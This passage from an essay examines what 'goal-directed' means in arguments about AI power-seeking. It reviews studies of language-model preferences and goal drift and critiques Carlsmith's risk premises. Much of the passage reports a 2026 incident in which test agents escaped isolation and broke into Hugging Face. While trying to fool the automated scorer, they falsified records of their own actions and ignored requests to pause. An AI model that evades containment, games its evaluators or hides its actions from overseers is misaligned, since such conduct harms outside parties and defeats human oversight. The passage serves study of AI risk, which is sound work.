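In a taxi-driving game, the classifiers could separate them but failed a later check. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions of trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The damaged policies should have scored lower, but they scored about the same. The classifiers had apparently learned something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is. Xu and Rivera report this as evidence against their own method, and it shows why a tester should try any new measure on a system that ought to fail.

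### Checking an AI's own answers

*Revealed Rationality* (2026), by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes ways to test the consistent sense of "goal-directed", in which a system's choices fit one utility function over a list that the tester wrote down beforehand. They rely on representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which prove that choices fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy certain axioms. The best-known theorems concern preferences over every conceivable option, which no tester can collect. Economists have since proved versions for a limited set of choices, and Andrews turns three of them into tests. In each, the tester invents questions, asks the model and checks its answers for contradictions, without needing to know the right answers.

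The first test's penalty for inconsistent probabilities is the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee, per dollar of ticket face value, by betting against them. In section 4, someone was 60% confident that it would rain and 60% confident that it wouldn't. A bookmaker could sell them a $1 ticket on each outcome for $1.20 in total and pay out $1, so the penalty is ten cents. The penalty is zero if and only if the probabilities are consistent.

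The second test concerns purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $2 and bananas $1, it buys four apples and two bananas. When the prices are reversed, it buys two apples and four bananas. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The first purchase suggests that the model prefers the first basket even to the second basket with $2 left over, and the second purchase suggests the opposite. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. The penalty is 0.2, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore any basket that would have saved 20% of the budget or less.

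The third test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain a model's bets. Suppose one kind of ticket pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it stays dry. Both cost 50 cents, and the model buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. Later, rain tickets cost 25 cents and dry ones still cost 50, and it buys ten rain tickets and twelve dry ones. In the first round it bets as if rain were more likely. In the second it bets as if dry weather were more likely, since it buys more dry tickets even though they cost twice as much. The model passes the second test because it couldn't have afforded the later set of tickets in the first round. It fails the third because no single belief about the weather explains both rounds, provided that each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the last.

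A model can fail the last two tests only because the tester decides in advance what counts as the same outcome. For example, a basket of fruit counts as the same outcome whenever the model buys it.

If a model passes, its answers fit some utility function, and Andrews stresses that no further test of the same answers could show otherwise. But a short test is easy to pass. A shopper who divided the $10 between apples and bananas at random each time would avoid contradictions, and so pass this two-question test, about 89% of the time. The tester needs many more questions and should report how often a random chooser would pass them. Andrews suggests using a second model to look for questions that expose contradictions, and asking the same question in different words.

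Passing doesn't show that a model is long-range. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. A model could then be a cautious pension manager in one batch and a reckless gambler in the next, and pass both times. Neither result would show that it has the same goals in both roles, or any goals after the questions stop. Andrews proposes using the penalties in training as well as in testing, but warns that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

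### What the tester has to report

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding agent is trying to make the tests pass, and repeatedly offers it two possible repairs for a bug. The resulting score means little unless the tester also reports the class of goals, the baseline, the situations tested and the time span.

Before the first trial, the tester should write down the class of goals, which might be "tests pass", "bug fixed" and "fewest lines changed". If none of the three predicts the agent's choices, the tester should report that result and test any new goal on new data.

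The baseline is the alternative description that the goal is compared with. Compared with a coin flip, a thermostat that always makes the right choice between heating and not heating scores the full 0.69 nats. Compared with the rule "heat below 18 degrees", it scores zero, because the rule predicts its choices as well as the goal does. A coin flip is also too weak a baseline for a coding agent. A simple script would be better, such as "choose the repair that edits the file named in the error message".

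The situations tested have to include some in which the candidate goals lead to different choices. Suppose the robot that keeps a hand on the wall always takes the turn that leads to the exit in ordinary mazes, but does so only half the time in mazes with a central exit. If one junction in ten is in a central-exit maze, the robot takes the correct turn 95% of the time and scores 0.49 nats for wanting to get out. On the central-exit mazes alone it scores zero. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that good behaviour by capable AI is weak evidence of good goals, because it may also serve bad ones. For the coding agent, the informative trials are those in which one repair fixes the bug and the other only gets past the tests.

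The time span is how far ahead the tester measures results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system directed at next week's outcomes must score at least as high for tomorrow's outcomes as for next week's, as long as tomorrow's facts include everything through which it could affect next week. So if the agent scores zero for every goal about those facts, the tester can also rule out aims about next week. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't imply one for next week. An agent that reliably makes the tests pass by the end of a session may have no preference about what happens to the code afterwards. To find out, the tester would have to give it choices that make a difference only after the session ends.

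## Weigh the evidence from present AI systems

Researchers have tested language models for goal-directedness in several of the senses listed in section 2, and a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI's agents produced unplanned evidence. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, is a baseline for judging the newer work. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the objectives people give them, but no public example of an AI seeking power for ends its developers hadn't intended.

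### Using ability towards a given goal

A model that builds a short tower when someone asks for a tall one may be bad at building, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities and resources to achieve a goal someone has given it, and they score it like this:

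GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

The random result comes from choosing actions by chance. The full-use result is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means the model matched chance, and a negative score means it did worse.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose there are three blocks, each with a random height between 5 and 10 cm. A random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 16.25 cm. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the tower it would build with estimates that good. If the simulated tower is 16 cm tall and the model's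 real one is 15.5 cm, they are 1 cm and 0.5 cm taller than the random average, so the model's score is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

In March and April 2025 they ran this task and three harder ones on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o could stack blocks almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

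The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. The order was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it collapsed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

This is evidence about the goal-predicted sense. The goal "build the tallest tower" predicted the models' moves better than chance, but less well than it would for an agent that cared only about the tower. A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep answers short and finish quickly. Their test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity.

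The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies. Most of today's agents reason this way, so the scores are a poor guide to how hard current systems try.

### Why task horizons measure ability

Evaluators often summarise progress in AI agents with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A long time horizon does not necessarily mean that a system has long-term goals.

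To finish a long task, a model must be able to do each step and must use that ability to reach the result. A model with the skills but little persistence would fail, as GPT-4o partly did with the blocks. So success on a long task is good evidence that the assigned goal predicts what the model does until the task ends. It is better evidence than a correct answer to a single question, because a long task gives the model more chances to stray from the goal.

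But in a time horizon test, the evaluator supplies the goal. The same model would presumably work as hard for the opposite result if instructed to. A freelance programmer may spend a month on one airline's booking system and the next month on a rival's without caring which airline does better. To find out what she cares about, we would have to see what she does when nobody is paying her, or what she would give up for an outcome no client requested. A time horizon test doesn't put a model in either kind of situation.

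The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish a day's work in minutes. A one-day horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model kept an aim for a day.

Longer horizons strengthen one part of section 5's two-line argument for AI risk, because they are evidence that an AI is competent. They don't supply the argument's missing reason why outcomes would matter to the AI.

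### Whether a model's preferences form a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for goal-directedness in the consistent sense. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary, they asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

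They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Each outcome gets a bell curve with an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fit could have been bad, and for small models it was worse.

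In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the fruit trader's, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected utility maximizer would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

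Large models' preferences over a list that the testers wrote in advance are far more consistent than chance. This result is substantive, and it goes against the view that a model's answers to such questions are noise. It is less clear how stable the preferences are when the questions are asked in different ways.

The forced choice has no option for indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels out a habit of answering "A", but the fitted utilities then describe a model's typical answer and may not predict its answer to a particular wording. Mazeika and colleagues report a more serious conflict. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright. A forecaster needs to know which of these answers the model would act on.

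All of these answers concern imaginary situations, and the model loses nothing by giving them. The larger models also had similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. A model could therefore rank events consistently because it has learned which ones people generally describe as better, and it might still do nothing to bring those events about.

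The content of the rankings matters more for the argument about power. Larger models tended to assign lower rankings to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't grow with size. They were also less willing to accept future changes to their own preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. These models distinguish between coercion and other routes to the same power, which Section 6's agents with random utilities would not do.

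### Looking for goals inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple program to estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity. In the largest models, its estimates predicted the model's choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. They then gave the models 20 scenarios in which one situation leads to another with some probability. In larger models, the value they gave the first situation more closely matched the value of its likely outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.

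These results support part of the goal-representing sense. The models internally track which outcomes rank higher, and they value some situations as means to others. But the goal-representing sense also requires a search for ways to reach the preferred outcome, and a model can rank outcomes without doing that search.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines this kind of internal probing with tests of behaviour. Changing the agent's task without making it harder did not disturb the agent much, and neither did adding tasks in which it had to reach one thing in order to reach another. Irrelevant cues that looked like goals did disturb it. An agent that follows such cues may contain information about its goal without the goal fully controlling what it does.

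### Whether mistakes point the same way

If an AI pursued a goal its makers didn't intend, we might expect its failures to have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for one by splitting a model's errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts at the same task. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. In the coding tasks, the target is to pass every test. If a model passes a test in a proportion p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, or random share of the error, is p.

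| Attempts that pass the test | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The random share of the models' errors rose with the length of their reasoning or the number of actions they took. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more random than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

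Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, a smaller share of the larger Qwen3 models' errors was random. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, the models' ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to move steadily.

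The paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The experiments give this some support, because an agent with a long-range goal has to stay on course over many steps, and these models became less consistent as the number of steps grew. But there are three reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

Making consistent errors isn't the same as having a consistent purpose. If a model always fails a test because the problem is too hard, 0% of its error counts as random, although it may have no wrong goal. Conversely, a burglar who picks a different house every night has a single aim, although his behavior looks unpredictable to any one householder.

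The random share of a model's error can rise while the consistent error, which is the dangerous part, shrinks or grows. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, half of it random, and its successor has an error of 0.10, of which 80% is random. The successor is more "incoherent", but its consistent error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.02. A forecaster can't tell from the random share alone how often an AI will do the same wrong thing.

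The last concerns the target, since an agent that passes every test by tampering with them has zero error on this measure. Hägele and colleagues say they don't think their tasks had meaningful flaws of this sort. They worry that when an objective is flawed, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, because better models will pursue that objective more reliably. Roughly this happened at OpenAI.

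### Whether a goal survives a long run

An agent can also begin with the right goal and lose it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how far agents move away from their normal behaviour when they meet competing goals, or after they have pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt while something pushed them towards a different goal. The researchers found evidence that this was partly because the agents became more likely to continue patterns from earlier in the run.

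Newer agents seem to stick to assigned goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models kept to the goal under pressure. But when the researchers started those models with a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, the models often continued the drift.

Both studies test whether an agent keeps an assigned goal, which is one half of the long-range sense. Both also suggest that an agent's goal at a given moment depends a good deal on its context, which makes it harder to say which aim belongs to the model. The model could still do harm, because it can pick up a bad aim from another agent's record as easily as a good one from a developer's instruction. *Inherited Goal Drift* also notes that drift offers some protection, since an agent that can't hold a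 goal for long can't carry out a long deception.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

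The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. In their view, most of the agents seemed to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Early reports had instead described a search for answers. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the agents had been looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's datasets.

The agents already had the answers. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how each agent got its answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all this did not improve the agents' scores.

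An AI system tagged the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| What the agent seemed to be after | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Whatever turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job another agent had assigned | 25 |
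| A way to reset the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tagging system labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. METR says it didn't have time to check the tags in detail. The tags came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In its own account, however, OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The exact numbers deserve little weight, but the broad finding fits what the agents did.

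#### Which goal predicts the behaviour?

Since some utility function would fit anything these agents did, the useful comparison is between particular goals.

If the agents' goal had been to do the task as instructed, they would have used only the weakness they had been told to use, but they didn't. They also didn't stop once they had the answer, as we would expect if their goal had been to find it. The goal "get the scorer to pass me", together with their false belief about the scorer, fits their behavior much better. It explains why agents that had found an answer by cheating kept working for days, why they tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and why newcomers were warned not to look at the answer too early. It also fits the investigators' finding that the agents aimed this falsification at the automated scorer and only rarely at people.

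This goal doesn't explain everything the agents did. Several gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. One agreed to end its run early with much of its budget left, reasoning that it probably had almost no chance of passing. Another abandoned an experiment because it might spoil that agent's own result. The agents seem to have weighed their own scores against the good of the group, and they didn't all do so in the same way.

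The investigators inferred these motives after reading the transcripts, so their explanation fits the evidence well but has not yet made a successful prediction. Someone could test it on new runs by telling the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents care about the scorer, nearly all of them should submit the answer and stop. If they keep gathering access, their goal must be wider.

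One of the investigators wrote a post about the breach on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter suggested a simpler reading. On this reading, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. This explains most of the table, but it does not easily explain the agents that sacrificed their own runs.

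#### Planning and consistency

The breach is strong evidence that the agents were goal-directed in the goal-representing sense, at least in what they wrote. One agent divided the problem of fooling the scorer into several approaches, assigned hundreds of pieces of work and delegated some of the coordination to other agents. Another, running out of budget, passed its notes to a new agent with the same task. But the investigators found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

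The evidence on consistency is mixed. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many had noted that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access while avoiding anything that would damage Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email a real researcher for data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

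These agents gave rules about conduct some weight, but usually too little to change the outcome. They resemble the coding agent in section 5, which dislikes tampering but does it when enough is at stake. Nobody had them choose between the same options in pairs, so we can't say whether their preferences formed a ranking. OpenAI describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and reports that some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Yudkowsky is right that the breach required some coherence, but the agents were evidently able to carry it out even though they sometimes got in each other's way.

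#### How far the goals reached

Whether the agents were long-range is the hardest question and matters most for the argument about AI risk. Their work lasted for days, continued after individual runs ended and spread to companies unconnected to the test. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing whatever might be useful to the collective, such as access, information and login details, and that one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

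In section 6's terms, this supports Goal Pursuit. Agents with many different tasks sought the same means and took them from people who hadn't agreed. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking, and the breach is at least a candidate. It doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents sought access to get a better test score. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of a connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

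The agents' readiness to help other agents is more relevant to the long-range sense than the hacking is. They were not instructed to help in the test, and the behaviour appeared in agents with different tasks. It could therefore be evidence of an aim that carries over between projects, as required in section 5. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. It also found that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

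The drift experiments make another explanation plausible. A newcomer to the message board found a long record of agents cooperating to cheat and may simply have continued the pattern. One cause OpenAI lists is that agents adopted goals from one another. If this explanation is better, the aim came from the situation, and the same model might show no interest in its peers elsewhere.

The situation was also unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that drove the incident used an exceptional amount of reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small part of the tens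 of thousands OpenAI launched, but the others may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have behaved better.

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The answers would show whether the model had aims of its own. To find them, researchers would have to test the same model in new situations, with solvable tasks, an honest account of the scorer or no message board. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated the model and closed it to researchers.

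## Write the argument with every premise stated

None of the five steps of the coherence argument in section 1 mentions how developers train AI, what buyers pay for or what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, so no finding about these things could make the argument stronger or weaker. Stating the missing premise lets such findings support or weaken the argument.

### A procedure for rewriting

1. Mark every use of the key term, including words that stand in for it. For "goal-directed", these include "maximizer", "coherent", "agent", "optimizes" and "wants".
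2. Next to each use, write down the sense that the line needs. The five senses in section 2 will usually be enough.
3. Find the first line that needs a stronger sense than the earlier lines have supported.
4. Insert a premise there that leads from the weaker sense to the stronger one. Word it so that some observation could count against it.
5. List the evidence for the new premise, and note which sense each piece of evidence supports.
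6. If the evidence supports only a weaker sense, weaken the premise to match, then weaken the conclusion until it follows.

The second step takes the most care because it must both follow from what came before and support the next step. A reader who checks only whether it follows will choose a weak sense, one who checks only whether it supports the next step will choose a strong sense, and neither will find anything wrong. If no single sense meets both requirements, the argument has a gap.

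### The coherence argument, line by line

Here is the faulty version, with the sense that each line needs.

| Line | Sense needed |
|---|---|
| 1. If an agent is incoherent, some series of choices will make it lose by its own lights. | Consistent |
| 2. A sufficiently capable AI will not lose in ways that humans can see. | (The term doesn't occur) |
| 3. So a sufficiently capable AI will look to humans like an expected utility maximizer. | Representable, to follow from lines 1 and 2; long-range, to support line 5 |
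| 4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous unless someone has designed their utility functions with great care. | Long-range |
| 5. So a sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous unless someone has designed it with great care. | Long-range |

Line 1 is safer if it mentions only circular preferences, because Thornley's agent with the egg and the album isn't a maximizer and yet never has to lose.

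The word "lose" also shifts meaning in line 2. In line 1 the agent loses by its own standards, but a human observer can see such a loss only by assuming something about what the agent wants, as listeners do with the fruit trader.

The main gap is at line 3. Lines 1 and 2 support only the representable sense of "goal-directed", but line 4 requires the long-range sense. A premise that fills the gap must explain why AI would be goal-directed in the long-range sense. The version below uses two of the four candidates from section 5, what buyers want and what training rewards.

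1. Developers will train AI systems on long tasks and grade them largely by results, because buyers will pay for results.
2. This training will remove circular or wasteful behaviour that lowers the score, so capable systems will be consistent about the outcomes their scores depend on.
3. It will also give some of these systems aims that carry over from one task to the next and usually outweigh the rules of conduct they have learned.
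4. For some of those aims, taking power from people will be a good means, and some system will expect to succeed at it.
5. So, unless developers notice and correct the problem, some capable AI systems will try to take power from people.

The conclusion now follows, and a reader can say which line they doubt. Line 1 has good support, since companies already sell coding agents and train them on tasks that a program can check. Line 2 is the only part of the coherence argument left, and deleting it would hardly affect the conclusion.

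Line 3 is the bridging premise. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for one half of it, that aims can outweigh rules, but weaker evidence for the other half, that aims carry over between tasks (see section 8). Line 4 is the step from Thorstad's Goal Pursuit claim to the Catastrophic Goal Pursuit claim, and it needs evidence about both the conflict of aims and the AI's chances of success.

A writer who wants to claim no more than this evidence supports would replace lines 3 to 5 with two others:

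3. It will also lead some of these systems to break rules in order to get the result they are working towards.
4. So, unless developers prevent it, some capable AI systems will take access that nobody has given them in order to complete their tasks.

This conclusion is much less alarming than the original and much harder to deny. A writer who wants the stronger conclusion can keep the longer argument and say how likely each premise is.

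### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this. His report is a useful model because he tries not to rely on the idea of maximizing a utility function. He defines the systems that concern him by three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion.
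- *Agentic planning*: they choose and carry out plans that serve their objectives, using a model of the world to predict the results.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model behind these plans is accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could say about as well as a human can what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

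He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The definitions exclude thermostats, forest fires and randomly twitching robots, which don't plan. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it uses plans to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

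In the terms of section 2, agentic planning is close to the goal-predicted sense. Carlsmith requires only that the system be similar enough to a planner with a model of the world that treating it as one gives the right predictions, whatever machinery is inside it. He also says that its objectives need not be long-term or the same in all circumstances, and that it may plan only when someone gives it a task, so an APS system doesn't have to be long-range. He names confusion about concepts in this area as one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

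The argument then has six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true.

| By 2070: | Probability in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
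| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith argues for the first two premises, that AI with goals will arrive, instead of deriving them from a theorem. Planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks that people want done. They may also be part of the most efficient way to build capable systems with available techniques, or emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

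He also notes, as reasons for doubt, that tasks such as translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning, and that highly specialised systems may do much of the economy's work. He puts a 20% chance on the second premise being false, partly because he distrusts his own feeling that a task obviously requires planning.

### What the numbers can and can't show

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. The multiplication is valid only because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and a 55% chance that the pavement will be wet. Rain wets pavements, so the chance of both is close to 50%, but multiplying gives 27.5%. Thorstad drops the conditions when he restates the argument from Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking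 AI (shorter version)*. That doesn't matter for judging whether each premise is true, but a reader who put probabilities on Thorstad's premises couldn't simply multiply them.

A long list of premises can also bias the result. If someone is reluctant to give any premise more than 90%, six premises will produce a combined probability of at most 53%, however strong the case is. A short list has the opposite problem, because a single premise can contain several unstated assumptions. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He had adjusted his numbers to be consistent, so the agreement is only a weak check.

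Carlsmith was unsure of these figures. The total ranged from about 1% with low estimates for every premise to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood. He considered adding a percentage point or two for disasters caused by power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the probabilities that a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave to the same premises. They gave the first three higher probabilities than he had (80%, 90% and 58%) and the last three much lower ones (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their six figures gives 0.2%, because combining a group's answers to each premise can give a different result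 from combining their overall answers.

Stating the premises separately shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that AI with these properties would arrive and that its power-seeking would be hard to prevent. They disagreed with him about how much damage it would do, whether people would contain it and whether humanity losing power would be an existential catastrophe. Evidence that AI can plan would do little to settle those disagreements.

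The 2021 figures are out of date. Carlsmith wrote then that AI systems either didn't plan agentically or lacked strategic awareness, which doesn't describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents divided up the work in writing and discussed what more access might bring them. If we set the first two premises to 100% and leave the other four alone, the product rises to 9.9%.

The breach is also relevant to premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith used the term "warning shots" for incidents in which early, strategically aware agents behave in ways that should alarm people, such as escaping from contained environments or getting unauthorised access to resources. Such incidents are evidence for premise 3 because they suggest that current training doesn't reliably prevent unintended power-seeking. Their effect on premise 4 depends on how people respond, since Carlsmith's main reason for doubting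 that premise was that people might act on warnings in time. He also cautioned that penalising a system for bad behaviour may only teach it to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, restates the problem as three requirements. The AI must be able to plan strategically, its motivations must extend over long periods, and its incentives must make seeking power the most rational choice. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly distinguishes an AI's capacity for planning, the content of its goals and its overall incentives.

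This restatement lists long-range goals separately, unlike the 2021 definition of an APS system. Carlsmith expects AI to meet the first two requirements, or something close to them, by default. He is less sure about the third, which depends on how easy a takeover would be and how well people can control AI. He thinks people who make the classic argument take the third requirement for granted because they imagine an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over in many ways. Tarsney's results point to the same assumption. He found that power-seeking is much easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach.

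### How a weaker definition changes the numbers

A writer can make the first premise of such an argument almost certain by choosing a weak sense of "agentic". This is legitimate, but the later premises must then also hold for systems that are agentic only in that weak sense. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Imagine 100 possible futures. In 45 of them, people widely use AI with long-range goals. Such AI does great damage by seeking power in 18 of these, and people permanently lose control in 9. In another 45, people widely use AI that pursues goals only within the task at hand. This AI does great damage by seeking power in 9 of these, and people permanently lose control in 1. In the other 10, people don't widely use either kind.

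| Sense of "agentic" | Agentic AI in wide use | Great damage, given that | Loss of control, given both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range | 45% | 40% | 50% | 9% |
| At least within a task | 90% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| The weak sense, then the strong one | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |

The weak definition doubles the first figure and lowers the next two. The results in the first two rows differ by only one point because the strong definition leaves out the single future in which people lose control to AI that pursues goals only within a task.

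The last row is an equivocation because its first figure uses the weak sense and the other two use the strong one, which nearly doubles the estimated risk. Someone could easily do this without noticing, by citing today's coding agents as proof that agentic AI is here and then taking the later probabilities from an essay about AI with lasting aims of its own.

Carlsmith's 2021 definition requires little about time horizons. He accounts for this later in the argument, where one of his reasons for doubting premise 4 is that the systems may have limited time horizons. Anyone who changes the definition has to estimate the probability of that premise again instead of reusing his 65%.

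### Hiding the premise in a definition of intelligence

A writer can also make the bridging premise seem to disappear by including goals in the meaning of "intelligent". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Suppose someone uses it to argue as follows:

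1. AI will become superintelligent.
2. Anything superintelligent is extremely good at achieving its goals.
3. So AI will have goals and be extremely good at achieving them.

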